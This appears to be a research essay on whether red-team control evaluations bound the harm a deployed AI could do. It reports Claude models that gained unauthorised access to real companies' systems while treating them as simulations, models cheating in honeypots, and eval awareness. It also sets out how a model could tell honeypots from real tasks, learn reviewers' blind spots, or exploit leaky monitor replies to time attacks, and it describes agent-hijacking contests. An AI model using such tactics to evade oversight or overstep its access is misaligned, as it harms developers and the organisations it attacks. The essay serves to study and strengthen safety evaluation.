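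An attack that works proves that the worst case is at least that bad. If the testers' best attack gets past the monitor 5% of the time, the best possible attack might succeed 6% of the time or 100%. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, whereas average performance can be estimated from a few hundred or a few thousand samples.

Let B be the average harm done by the best attack that the red team found. If the testers had only the information a deployed model would have, B can't exceed R, the value of the best strategy that reacts to its history. B is then a floor under R, and a safety case needs a ceiling. Telling the testers the draws as well (information relaxation) raises the most they could do from R to C, the clairvoyant value, but they still have to find the attack that does it. Their result is a ceiling on R only if:

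C − B ≤ C − R

The search must fall short by no more than the extra knowledge adds. Suppose R is 4 and C is 6. If testers who know the draws reach 5, their result is a valid ceiling even though their search was imperfect. If they reach only 3, the ceiling is too low, but the developer can't tell this from the result alone.

### What a clean test record rules out

Suppose the testers try 3,000 harmful actions, chosen at random from a large collection, and the monitor catches every one. If the monitor misses a fraction p of the collection, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. So at 95% confidence, the test excludes only miss rates above about one in a thousand. To exclude rates above one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a miss.

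Carlini and colleagues give a more extreme example. If a system fails once in a billion random cases, a test of a million cases has just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

These figures describe actions picked at random, but an attacker can choose which actions to try. If the rare misses have something in common that an attacker can reproduce, a miss rate of 0.1% in the test could become 100% in the attack. But a deployed model would also find it hard to discover such a quirk by trying harmful actions at random. If one in 10,000 gets through, the model would set off about 10,000 alarms before its first success, and most companies would have shut it down long before then. A model that starts with a good guess about where the monitor fails is a greater danger.

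Testers with full access can also study the monitor's internal computations and search for the actions most likely to fool it, which finds rare errors far more efficiently than random trials. If a capable attacker who searches this way finds nothing, Carlini and colleagues regard that as strong evidence that chance alone won't produce a failure. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the attacker searched, which researchers in one field have measured quite carefully.

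### When attackers with less access do better

An attacker can often make an image classifier, a program that decides what a picture shows, name the wrong object by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Some attackers have full access, meaning they have the program's code and weights, while others have limited access and may see only its answers. By the reasoning of the bounding argument, the best possible full-access attack is at least as good as the best possible limited-access one. But among the attacks that researchers ran, limited-access attacks sometimes did better than full-access ones.

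*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Like an informed red team, its attackers knew everything about a defence except how its random choices would turn out.

One of the defences converted the colours in each picture into a different code before classifying it. When its inventors attacked it with full access, it still classified 80% of pictures correctly. Pictures they had prepared against a different classifier, without using the defended one, reduced its accuracy to 67%, which was a sign that their full-access attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues built a better full-access attack, which reduced the accuracy to 30%. A classifier trained in a similar way, but without the colour code, kept about 50%, so the defence had made things worse.

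A full-access attacker usually calculates which small changes to the picture would increase the classifier's error, makes those changes and repeats the calculation. The colour code spoiled this calculation but left the errors in place. The inventors' attack got stuck, and they took this as evidence that the classifier was strong. The pictures prepared elsewhere didn't depend on the calculation, so they still fooled the classifier.

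Athalye and colleagues found that seven of the nine defences owed their apparent strength to this kind of effect. They defeated six completely and one partially. Some of the seven relied on random draws. The inventors of one of these reported 33% accuracy under the best attack they had tried, and believed that a stronger attack, covering more of the possible draws, would be computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero without knowing the draws. The inventors' test had greatly underestimated what a fixed plan could do, even though the draws were fresh each time and an attacker could gain nothing by learning them.

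The other two defences held up about as well as their inventors had reported. The inventors of one had run every test that Athalye and colleagues suggest for detecting this kind of failure, so a careful evaluation was possible even in 2018.

### How the comparison became a standard check

Carlini and colleagues turned these lessons into a checklist. Evaluators should run both full-access and limited-access attacks and compare them picture by picture, because a full-access attack can do better on average but miss cases that a limited-access one finds. They should also check whether doubling the length of the search improves the result, and try the attack on a deliberately broken system. If the defence uses random draws, they should fix the draws and confirm that the attack succeeds, because an attack that fails even then probably contains a mistake.

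*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes the comparison as the typical method. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) observes that some researchers had come to treat a short list of warning signs, including this one, as a sufficient test, although a defence can pass it and still owe its strength to hindering the attacker's search. Carlini and colleagues had warned that a completely ineffective defence might satisfy their whole checklist.

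Comparing attackers with full and limited access can only prove that a search for attacks was bad. If the limited-access attackers do better, the full-access attack is certainly weaker than it could be. But even if they do worse, both attacks may be weak. For example, a full-access attack might succeed 40% of the time and a limited-access one 30%, when the best possible attack would succeed 90% of the time.

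Language models have made the problem harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the strongest attacks on image classifiers used to come from automated full-access searches, but the best attacks on language models often come from human experts. A program can improve an attack on an image gradually because the image can change by tiny amounts, whereas text changes a word at a time and the number of possible texts is practically unlimited. People can also exploit things that are hard to express as a quantity to maximise. So attackers who never look at a language model's weights often beat programs that use them. By the rule for image classifiers, this means that the full-access searches are weak.

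Rando and colleagues also describe a problem with using one language model to judge whether an attack on another has produced something harmful, as researchers often do. A defence that filters outputs in much the same way as the judge can score almost perfectly, because the judge doesn't count the harmful outputs that the filter misses. A control evaluation could have the same problem if its monitor and judge were similar models. Testers might find a real blind spot in the monitor, but the judge would record no harm. Evaluators can avoid this when an ordinary program can check the outcome, such as whether a certain file has changed.

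Some researchers are more optimistic because newer models are demonstrably harder to attack than older ones. But a bound on a learning attacker must hold for the worst attacks, and Rando and colleagues reply that performance against those has barely improved, though it may have improved against typical attacks.

Outsiders have often corrected weak evaluations. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that later attacks got past more than 50 published defences, but predicts that this will happen less often with language models, because testing them takes more time and money than many researchers have. A company's internal control protocol may get no outside testing at all. The attacks themselves can also be graded. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attacks on machine-learning models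 by how well they reveal a model's true worst case. A similar ranking of red teams would help a developer decide how far to trust a failed attack.

### What more searchers can find

A developer can also hire more people. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. To hijack an agent, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it does something its user never asked for. Participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 leading models in the contest.

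They managed this with limited access. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), participants used a web page that showed the agent's response to each attempt, and the organisers hid the models' names. The main part of the contest lasted two weeks and covered 37 kinds of harmful behaviour. On average, each participant made about 600 attempts, and each model received about 19,000.

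The number of attempts matters most for attacks that are hard to find. Suppose only one attempt in 5,000 succeeds against a certain model. A small team that made 3,000 attempts would have a 55% chance of finding nothing, while 19,000 attempts would fail to find anything only about 2% of the time. (This treats every attempt as an independent guess. Real participants learn from their failures and have different ideas, which helps, but they also try many of the same things.)

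CAISI doesn't report how a small team would have done against the same 13 models, so the contest can't show how much the extra people contributed. It does show that developers' testing before release left weaknesses that outsiders could find within weeks. The models also differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and more capable models weren't always safer.

In later tests, attacks that had worked against the harder models often worked against the easier ones, but the reverse was rare. A red team might therefore get more from its time by practising on a system harder to fool than the one it has to test. The organisers also held more than one contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

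### A public standard and servers that leaked

The participants in that contest attacked working systems, but a red team that studies only a protocol's design may miss errors that arise when someone builds it. A well-documented example from cryptography began in 1998, with the encryption web browsers used to protect passwords and payments.

A browser would put a secret into a format set by a published standard, then encrypt it with the server's public key. The server would decrypt it and check the format. Daniel Bleichenbacher discovered that some servers' replies revealed whether the format was right, which is at most one bit of information per reply. In *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, he showed that an attacker could use these replies to decrypt a secret someone else had sent, by choosing each message based on earlier replies. In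 experiments this took between 300,000 and 2 million messages. Cryptographers had known that such attacks were possible in theory, but had usually assumed that the attacker would need to see complete decrypted messages.

The standard was public, but the encryption system's documentation was unclear about how a server should report errors, so programmers had made different choices. Bleichenbacher reports that a colleague, Hal Finney, checked three servers and found that two leaked the information and one did not. Even a tester who knew the design perfectly would have had to examine each server to learn whether it was vulnerable.

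The designers of the web's encryption kept the old format and told programmers to make their servers respond identically whether or not the format was right. By 2017 this advice was almost two decades old, and recent studies had found most of the freely available software secure. Böck, Somorovsky and Young then scanned public servers and found the weakness in products from nine vendors and software projects (*Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, 2018). It affected 27 of the 100 most popular domains, including Facebook and PayPal. As proof, they used the flaw to sign a message with Facebook's private key.

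Böck and colleagues needed only minor variations on the 1998 attack. Some servers sent the same error message in every case, but their behaviour still varied in other ways, such as whether they closed the connection. In a plain-language account, *The ROBOT Attack*, the researchers write that the flaw was "hiding in plain sight". Neither the vendors nor other researchers seem to have looked properly, although the attack was famous and everything they needed was public.

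Böck and colleagues found more vulnerable servers when they made small changes to their scan, and they expected further changes to find still more. They also warned that a server could pass the test and still be at risk if it shared its key with a vulnerable one. WhatsApp's main page passed, for instance, but several vulnerable servers held a certificate that was also valid for its address, so an attacker could have used them to impersonate it. A company that tests one copy of a monitor and then installs it in ten places could have a similar problem if one installation returns more detailed error messages than the others.

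The search continued for years. *Everlasting ROBOT* (Kario, 2023) found that vulnerable software was still common and attacked several programs by measuring only how long they took to decrypt a message. In July 2026 the internet's standards body gave up on repairing the old method. *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2* (Aviram, 2026) forbids its use in the last version of the encryption system that still allowed it, partly because new variants of the attack had appeared every few years. Developers of control protocols may sometimes be able to do the same. If a monitor's detailed replies to the untrusted model are hard to make safe, it may take less work to stop sending them than to keep looking for leaks.

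### Whether knowledge can make up for a weak search

Defenders of the bounding argument can accept all of this and still have a good reply, because a deployed model also has to search, and with less information. The red team only needs to do at least as much harm as the deployed model actually would, not find the best possible attack. A large advantage in knowledge may be enough for that, even if the testers search rather badly.

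Research on image classifiers gives this reply some support. Carlini and colleagues report that on common image datasets, full-access attacks usually need no more than 100 or 1,000 steps to reach their best result. Limited-access attacks often need many times more, and some send over 100,000 queries. A deployed model that a company shuts down after a few alarms couldn't make nearly that many attempts, while testers with a copy of the monitor can fail as often as they like.

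But the colour-code defence is a counterexample. Its inventors had full access and unlimited attempts, yet their attacks did worse than one that never queried the defended classifier. That attack relied on what different classifiers have in common. Limiting a deployed model's attempts wouldn't protect a monitor if the model had similar general knowledge, because it might succeed on its first attempt.

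Evaluators could test the reply by running two groups of attackers against the same protocol. One group would get the complete system, including the monitor's weights, and several weeks to prepare. The other would get only the information and feedback that a deployed model would have, and would work under the real protocol for the planned length of the deployment or until the protocol shut it down. The two groups should be equally skilled, so evaluators could use copies of the same model in both.

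If the second group did more harm, the informed group's result would not be a bound. If the informed group did more harm in total, evaluators should still look for tasks on which only the second group succeeded, since each would involve an attack that the informed group could have found but didn't. If there were no such tasks, and the informed group was far ahead, the defenders' reply would look quite strong for that protocol and for attackers of about that skill. CAISI's contest provides something like the second group, although its participants could continue after any number of failures. It had no informed group to compare them with.

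Evaluators could also plant errors in a copy of the monitor and count how many each group finds, much as Carlini and colleagues recommend trying an attack on a deliberately broken system. If the informed group found 18 out of 20 and the other group found three, this would be good evidence that knowledge outweighs the faults of the search. But 18 out of 20 would probably overstate the informed group's ability to find the monitor's real errors, because evaluators can only plant the kinds of error they have thought of.

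## Telling test tasks from real ones

After launch, a developer can keep checking a model by mixing honeypots into its real work. These are disguised tests in which nothing of value is at stake, and the developer records what the model does. If the model misbehaves in one, the developer can catch it before it has done much damage. Honeypots may also deter a model that has not yet encountered one, since any chance to misbehave could be a test.

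All of this depends on the model being unable to tell honeypots from real work. If it could recognise every honeypot, it could behave well on those and cause harm only in real work, and it would look trustworthy in the developer's records. Recognising only some honeypots also helps an attacker, and the size of the advantage is simple to calculate.

### Measuring how separable the tasks are

A sorter is any rule that labels each task as real or as a test. Its success on real tasks means little on its own, because a sorter that labelled everything real would get all of them right. What matters is how much more often it applies the label "real" to real tasks than to tests. The largest gap that any sorter can achieve is the total variation distance between the two kinds of task:

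TV = max over all sorters of [P(labelled real | real task) − P(labelled real | test)]

The total variation distance between test tasks and real ones is 0 if the two kinds look exactly alike and 1 if some sorter never makes a mistake. A sorter that is right 80% of the time on each kind labels 80% of real tasks and 20% of test tasks as real. The difference is 0.6, so the distance is at least 0.6.

Suppose that half of all tasks are tests and that a model wants to do ten harmful acts without landing on one. If it can't sort, each act has a 50% chance of landing on a test, and the chance that all ten miss is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. Now give the model the 80% sorter and let it act only on tasks it judges to be real. Out of every 100 tasks it labels 40 real ones and 10 tests as real, so each act has a 20% chance of landing on a test. All ten acts now miss with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. With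 a 90% sorter the figure is 35%. (This treats the sorter's errors on different tasks as independent.)

If the developer catches every harmful act on a honeypot and shuts the model down after the first, a model that can't tell honeypots from real tasks gets away with one harmful act on average. A model that sorts them with 80% accuracy averages four, and one with 90% accuracy averages nine. To bring the 80% sorter's risk of being caught back to 50% per act, the developer would need four honeypots for every real task.

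A small total variation distance doesn't guarantee safety, because an attacker can act only on the tasks it is most confident are real. For example, a sorter might recognise one real task in ten with complete certainty and label everything else a test. Its gap would be only 0.1, yet the model could act on 100 of every 1,000 real tasks with no risk of hitting a honeypot. A developer therefore also needs to know how confidently the best sorter can pick out a few real tasks.

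Long tasks are harder to disguise than short ones. If a task has ten independent steps, and the real and test versions of each step are 0.1 apart, the distance between the two versions of the whole task can be as much as 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.65.

### The half that testers cannot study

A developer can let an informed red team study every honeypot it has for as long as the testers like. But the total variation distance depends equally on the real tasks, and nobody can show the testers the real tasks of the coming months, because neither the developer nor its customers know yet what they will be.

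This makes real work different from the other things a red team may not know. The developer can reveal a random draw, and a longer search can find a monitor's blind spot. But there are no agreed odds for future work, and searching can't produce it, while the deployed model receives it every day. So even a red team that finds the best attack its knowledge allows can underestimate the harm. If it can build only a sorter that is 80% accurate and the deployed model eventually reaches 90%, it will report an average of four harmful acts when the true figure is closer to nine.

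Evaluators could tell the red team which tasks in the test are honeypots. The testers would then avoid them all, and honeypots would look useless, just as random checks look useless to testers who know which changes a person will read. A less drastic option is to label every task as a honeypot or a real task and make a chosen share of the labels wrong. Testers whose labels are right 90% of the time can do at least as well as a deployed model that tells honeypots from real tasks no more accurately, provided that the testers use the labels well and the model has no more certainty about any particular group of tasks than the labels provide. Evaluators would still have to estimate how accurate a deployed model might become, but they could at least state their estimate openly and revise it as new evidence comes in.

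There is a good case that the deployed model would not get much better at telling test tasks from real ones. Seeing more tasks doesn't by itself teach a model to sort them, because it also needs to find out whether its guesses were right. That usually takes a later event that reveals whether a task was a test, and each such test-or-real label adds at most one bit of information to the model's transcript.

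A developer controls many of these labels. It can keep test results out of everything the model reads, including other copies' notes. It can also wait a random length of time before responding to a failed test, because an immediate response would reveal that the task was a test. The drawback is that a model that has just failed a honeypot keeps working during the delay.

Withholding labels works less well if the model already knows what the tests look like. Some tests may have been in its training data, and under Kerckhoffs's principle the developer should assume that an attacker knows all of them. The red team knows them too, so this knowledge alone gives the deployed model no advantage. But the deployed model also sees real tasks, and a model that knows the tests and sees many tasks of both kinds may get better at telling them apart, even without labels. The case for assuming that this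 ability stays fixed is therefore strongest when the developer keeps both the honeypots and their results secret, but an evaluation with a fully informed red team isn't supposed to rely on keeping the honeypots secret.

### Tests made from past work

Testers can study past tasks but not future ones. If the two are similar enough, the developer can build honeypots from some past tasks and let the red team practise on others as a substitute for future tasks.

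OpenAI has built tests from ordinary conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut past conversations off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply. Models judged these conversations to be tests about as often as they judged real use to be a test, and far less often than they recognised traditional tests.

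The method also gave fairly good forecasts of models' behaviour after release. In 13 comparisons where the rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right seven times. But for one kind of cheating, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

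Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and the age of the conversations mattered less. Williams and colleagues calculate that with a perfect copy of the environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for using old work to stand in for new, at least over a few months, but less so for agents, because their tasks depend heavily on files and programs that a developer would have to reproduce. Most of the experiments left out programming agents, business customers and OpenAI's own employees, although Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools for agents inside the company.

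Honeypots pose an extra difficulty because most real tasks offer no opportunity for serious misconduct. A developer can search its records for the rare tasks that do. If one in 500 is suitable, making 100 honeypots requires 50,000 old tasks, which a large company may well have. Otherwise the developer has to write the opportunity into an old task, which makes that part of the test artificial.

After launch, the developer can show its testers each month's real tasks at the end of the month and measure again how well a sorter tells them from the honeypots. The testers would always be a month behind, but they would no longer rely entirely on guesses made before launch. The method is weakest when the work changes suddenly, for example when the company gives the model a new kind of job.

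### How well models recognise tests

Researchers have mostly measured recognition by showing a model a record of an interaction and asking whether it came from a test. Needham and colleagues did this in *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (2025). They tested nine leading models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. The score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The 80% sorter in the example above would score 0.80.

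Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three families of closed-source models the newest one scored highest. Each score implies a lower bound on the total variation distance between the tests and the real use in this collection. If a model scores A, some cut-off on its ratings must produce a gap of at least 1 − √(2(1 − A)) between the two. For a score of 0.89, that is about 0.53.

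The figures may be a poor guide to how well models recognise honeypots. Many of the tests were short questions and answers, which nobody would use to tempt an agent into sabotage. A carefully made honeypot could be much harder to recognise. But a model might also hide its ability to recognise tests by answering wrongly on purpose, and Li and colleagues say that neither they nor earlier researchers have tested for this. Their examples of real use came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic. Like a red team, researchers who measure recognition must find a substitute for the real work.

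Newer models often consider whether they are being tested without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, considered whether it was being evaluated. Anthropic's own report on the model, quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The figure for three earlier models was 32–36%. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

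A model can consider that it might be in a test without being able to tell tests from real tasks. If it suspected a test in every task, real or not, its total variation gap would be zero and it could not use its suspicion to choose when to attack. To measure how well Mythos 5.2 distinguishes tests from real tasks, we would also need to know how often it suspects a test during real work.

It is also unclear how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. cheema objects that Anthropic's report gives little or no estimate of this effect, in either direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they suspected a test. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant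 difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially. A false description of what the test measured pushed the results in the opposite direction to a true one.

A small forum experiment fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told models that a honeypot belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34% of runs without this information and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and the author calls it very tentative.

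A control evaluation assumes that the model will attack, so how well models recognise tests matters more than how often they behave well. Their recognition scores are high enough that a red team that treats honeypots as indistinguishable from real work would probably underestimate the danger.

### When models took real systems for simulations

Models also mistake real tasks for tests. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models' instructions wrongly described the task as a simulation with no internet access, when a faulty set-up had left them connected to the real internet.

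Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models kept describing their surroundings as simulated, and Anthropic accepted this. It later decided that it had done so too hastily, and in its September assessment it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased: they tended to discount or misread evidence that the systems were real when that evidence was an obstacle to finishing the task.

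The clearest support comes from Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the history of the task, and these copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. Anthropic also re-ran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the environment was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It therefore seems to have been able to tell test tasks from real ones better than it did during the incident. Some of its statements may not have reflected what it had worked out, though Anthropic calls its evidence for this weak.

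The other models' mistakes differed. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and decided it was a complete replica. It eventually noticed its error and stopped, but in most of Anthropic's re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

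It would be risky to conclude from this that deployed models are bad at telling tests from real tasks. These models were trying to finish an exercise they had been given, and believing it was a simulation allowed them to continue. A model that wanted to sabotage its developer would have a different incentive, because it would miss an opportunity whenever it mistook a real task for a test. If it had the same bias anyway, it would be a weaker attacker. For example, if it recognised only 40% of real tasks instead of 80%, and still mistook 20% of tests for real tasks, a third of its acts would land on honeypots, and its chance of acting ten times without hitting one would fall from 11% to about 2%.

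Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world because the runs can't show how often these models would judge a real system to be simulated.

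## Facts about a workplace that can be learned only there

A deployed model learns about its workplace as well as its tasks. Within a few weeks it may have notes showing that one reviewer approves almost everything late on Fridays, or that nobody looks at alarms before morning when a certain manager is on call. Neither fact is in the written protocol. They may not yet be true when the red team does its work, because the company may not have hired those reviewers or given them more changes than they can read.

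Evaluators know the odds of a random draw and can look up its result, but nobody knows the odds that a team will be short of staff next August, or how it would then share out the work. Evaluators could instead test the protocol in many workplaces, real or simulated, and average the results.

### Why an average over workplaces can be too low

Suppose reviewers in every workplace are overloaded on one weekday, and which day it is varies by workplace. A harmful change gets through 60% of the time on that day and 5% on the other four. A fixed plan that always attacks on a Tuesday succeeds (60% + 4 × 5%) / 5, or 16%, of the time on average across many workplaces, and no other fixed day does better. But a deployed model stays in one workplace. It can submit honest work for a few weeks, notice which day reviews are hasty, and then attack only on that day, with a 60% chance of success.

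The evaluators could allow for this by leaving the attack in each test workplace long enough to find the day when reviewers miss the most harmful changes, but this works only if the test workplaces have such a day. If the evaluators simulate reviewers who miss 16% of harmful changes every day of the week, the average will match real workplaces exactly, but there will be no bad day for the attack to find, and even a perfect red team will report 16%.

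An average can mislead even when the attacker learns nothing. If nine offices let through 5% of harmful changes and a tenth lets through 40%, the average is 8.5%, which understates the risk in the tenth office. Copies of a model that work in all ten offices and share notes could also send their harmful changes to the worst one. Evaluators should report results for the worst workplaces as well as the average, although the real workplace may be worse than any they tested.

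### When the protocol changes after the test

A change to the protocol or the staff can make an attacker's knowledge useless, as redrawing a kept draw does. But a company may make such a change by accident, when someone goes on leave or a deadline moves. Suppose the attacker needs three weeks to find the overloaded day and attacks at a steady rate throughout. If the day moves every four weeks, the attacker averages only 27%.

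An attacker that waits until it has found the day loses less, because it makes fewer attempts but each still has a 60% chance of success. Moving the day every four weeks therefore limits the number of well-aimed attacks but does little against a model that needs only one.

Each change also creates a protocol that the red team hasn't tested. If a company changes its monitoring once a month, and each change has a 5% chance of opening a serious gap, the chance of at least one such gap in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. A model that works under the protocol every day may notice the gap before the developer does. The developer can repeat the test whenever it replaces the monitor or rewrites the rules, but is much less likely to do so when reviewers gradually read less carefully, because nobody decided on that change or announced it.

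These figures are invented, and how much attackers gain from local knowledge has to be measured. Some of the best evidence comes from experiments in which governments varied how they inspected people who had a reason to break the rules.

### Inspecting fish markets in Chile

Low- and middle-income Chileans eat more Pacific hake than any other fish, and overfishing has put it in danger. The government bans catching and selling it every September, when it reproduces. The fishermen work at night from hundreds of scattered villages, so Sernapesca, the national fisheries service, chose to enforce the ban at the outdoor markets where most people buy hake. Vendors travel in groups, called circuits, that set up in different neighbourhoods on set days of the week.

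In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) ran an experiment with Sernapesca during the September 2015 ban, covering 106 circuits in central Chile outside the capital. They randomly assigned 83 circuits to inspections and left the other 23 without. Inspectors could confiscate illegal hake and fine the vendor $200, about two weeks' earnings. In some areas the government also sent letters, flyers and posters asking consumers not to buy hake that month.

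The inspections varied in timing and frequency. Inspectors were to visit 39 circuits at the same times every week and 44 on days the researchers picked at random. Separately, 34 circuits were due for about two visits a week and 49 for one.

To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent 29 mystery shoppers, who made about 900 visits and asked to buy hake even if none was on display. Most were women in their forties, like the markets' usual customers. The shoppers didn't know which markets were being inspected, and the inspectors didn't know there was an experiment.

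The share of stalls offering hake fell by 36 percentage points during the month even in the comparison markets. The table shows how much further it fell under each kind of inspection, counting hake in any form.

| Kind of inspection | Circuits | Additional fall in stalls offering hake (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable days | 39 | 6 |
| Unpredictable days | 44 | 19 |
| Frequent visits | 34 | 7 |
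| Less frequent visits | 49 | 16 |

If predictability made no difference, a gap as large as the one between 6 and 19 would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. For the gap between 7 and 16, the figure is 28%. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak write that frequent visits "backfired", but this result supports only the weaker conclusion that the extra visits brought no visible benefit. The researchers estimate that these visits nearly doubled the cost of enforcement.

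The inspectors also didn't fully follow the plan. They never reached about 31% of the circuits assigned to them, and they visited 22% of the comparison circuits at least once. Both departures probably made inspections look less effective than they were. Circuits with unpredictable schedules averaged slightly more visits than those with predictable ones, about 2.7 against 2.4, but this difference seems too small to explain much of the gap in sales.

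### How the vendors learned to evade inspection

An inspection makes a vendor expect more inspections, which is a reason to stop selling hake, but it also shows the vendor how inspectors work, which makes the next inspection easier to get through without being caught. A vendor might notice that inspectors rarely open the coolers at the back of a stall. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak think that vendors who received frequent visits learned such things sooner, and that within the month this learning outweighed the extra deterrence. The weekly figures fit their explanation. Vendors in the two groups behaved alike at first, but by the end of September those with more frequent visits were selling more hake.

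The mystery shoppers recorded two main ways vendors evaded the ban. Some hid their hake, often in a cooler behind the price board, and sold it to customers who asked. Others put it on ice and claimed to have bought it in August, before the ban. The rules forbade selling hake in any form, but inspectors were much less likely to fine a vendor who said the fish was frozen stock.

Few vendors hid or froze their hake at the beginning of the month. By the end, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected circuits were doing so, as were almost all vendors who had received four visits. In circuits that had only the consumer campaign, the shoppers found no hiding or freezing after the first week or so, which suggests that vendors did it to get past the inspectors.

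Much of the fish sold as frozen seems to have been fresh. Selling hake as "frozen" became more common in the second half of the month, when fish caught in August should have been running out. Stalls with freezers were no more likely to sell it than stalls without. Many vendors admitted to the shoppers that the fish was fresh.

These evasions made the inspections look more successful than they were. Inspections alone reduced the share of stalls displaying fresh hake by 18 percentage points relative to the comparison markets. When the researchers also counted hidden and frozen hake, the reduction was 13 points, and they could no longer rule out chance. The inspectors' reports were even more misleading, because they recorded illegal hake at only 11% of the stalls inspected, about a third of the rate the shoppers found. A developer that judged a protocol by the number of alarms could make the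 same mistake.

Vendors also moved their sales to different days. In the second half of the month, the same vendor was more likely to offer hake on weekdays without an inspection than on weekdays with one. This would help explain why predictable visits had so little effect. This evidence is weaker than the comparison between schedules, because Sernapesca chose which markets to visit within a circuit partly for convenience.

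### Drunk drivers and police checkpoints in India

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) studied similar learning on the roads of Rajasthan, India, in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*. Their experiment, in 2010 and 2011, covered 223 police stations, 147 of which set up evening checkpoints to catch drunk drivers. Such checks had been extremely rare. Surveyors spent 925 nights in the areas of the other 76 stations and saw only seven checkpoints.

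Each police chief ranked the three best roads for catching drunk drivers. Some stations then held every checkpoint on the top-ranked road, on the same day of the week. Others moved their checkpoints among the three roads and held them on random days. The stations held one to three checkpoints a week for one to three months.

Across all 147 stations, night-time accidents fell by 17% and deaths by 25% over the campaign and the 90 days after it. Most of the improvement came from the stations with rotating checkpoints, where accidents fell by 35% and deaths by 36%. Fixed checkpoints had no statistically significant effect on either. The difference between the two strategies was significant for accidents but not for deaths. *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, gives falls of 29% and 30% for rotating checkpoints, based on an earlier version of the analysis.

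Drivers seem to have learned where the fixed checkpoints were. At stations with fixed checkpoints, each additional checkpoint a week was associated with about 0.5 fewer drivers caught per night, against an average of 1.3. The number caught did not fall in this way at stations with rotating checkpoints. Drivers could avoid a fixed checkpoint they knew about by taking another road, but after meeting a rotating one they still didn't know where the next would be.

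More frequent checks didn't backfire here as they did in Chile. Accidents fell further at stations that checked more often, although the estimates are too imprecise to show by how much. The results may differ because vendors in Chile learned from repeated inspections how to pass the next one, whereas taking several breathalyser tests doesn't help a drunk driver pass another. If so, the risk of checking too often depends on whether each check reveals a weakness that will still be there next time.

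Drivers' reactions also varied from road to road. After the campaign, the police held one last checkpoint at every station, always on the second-best road. Stations with fixed checkpoints had never checked that road. The police caught about 32% fewer drunk drivers there than at stations that had held no checkpoints, even though drivers avoiding the fixed checkpoints might have moved to that road. That average is imprecise, but the fall was clearer soon after the campaign and wore off in about 39 days.

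To explain this, Banerjee and colleagues fitted a model of what drivers believed. They estimated that a driver who knew a crackdown had begun would at first have expected a checkpoint on the second road on about 12% of nights, but on the third road on only 6%. Drivers therefore stayed away from the second road even where the police never checked it, and soon went back to the third.

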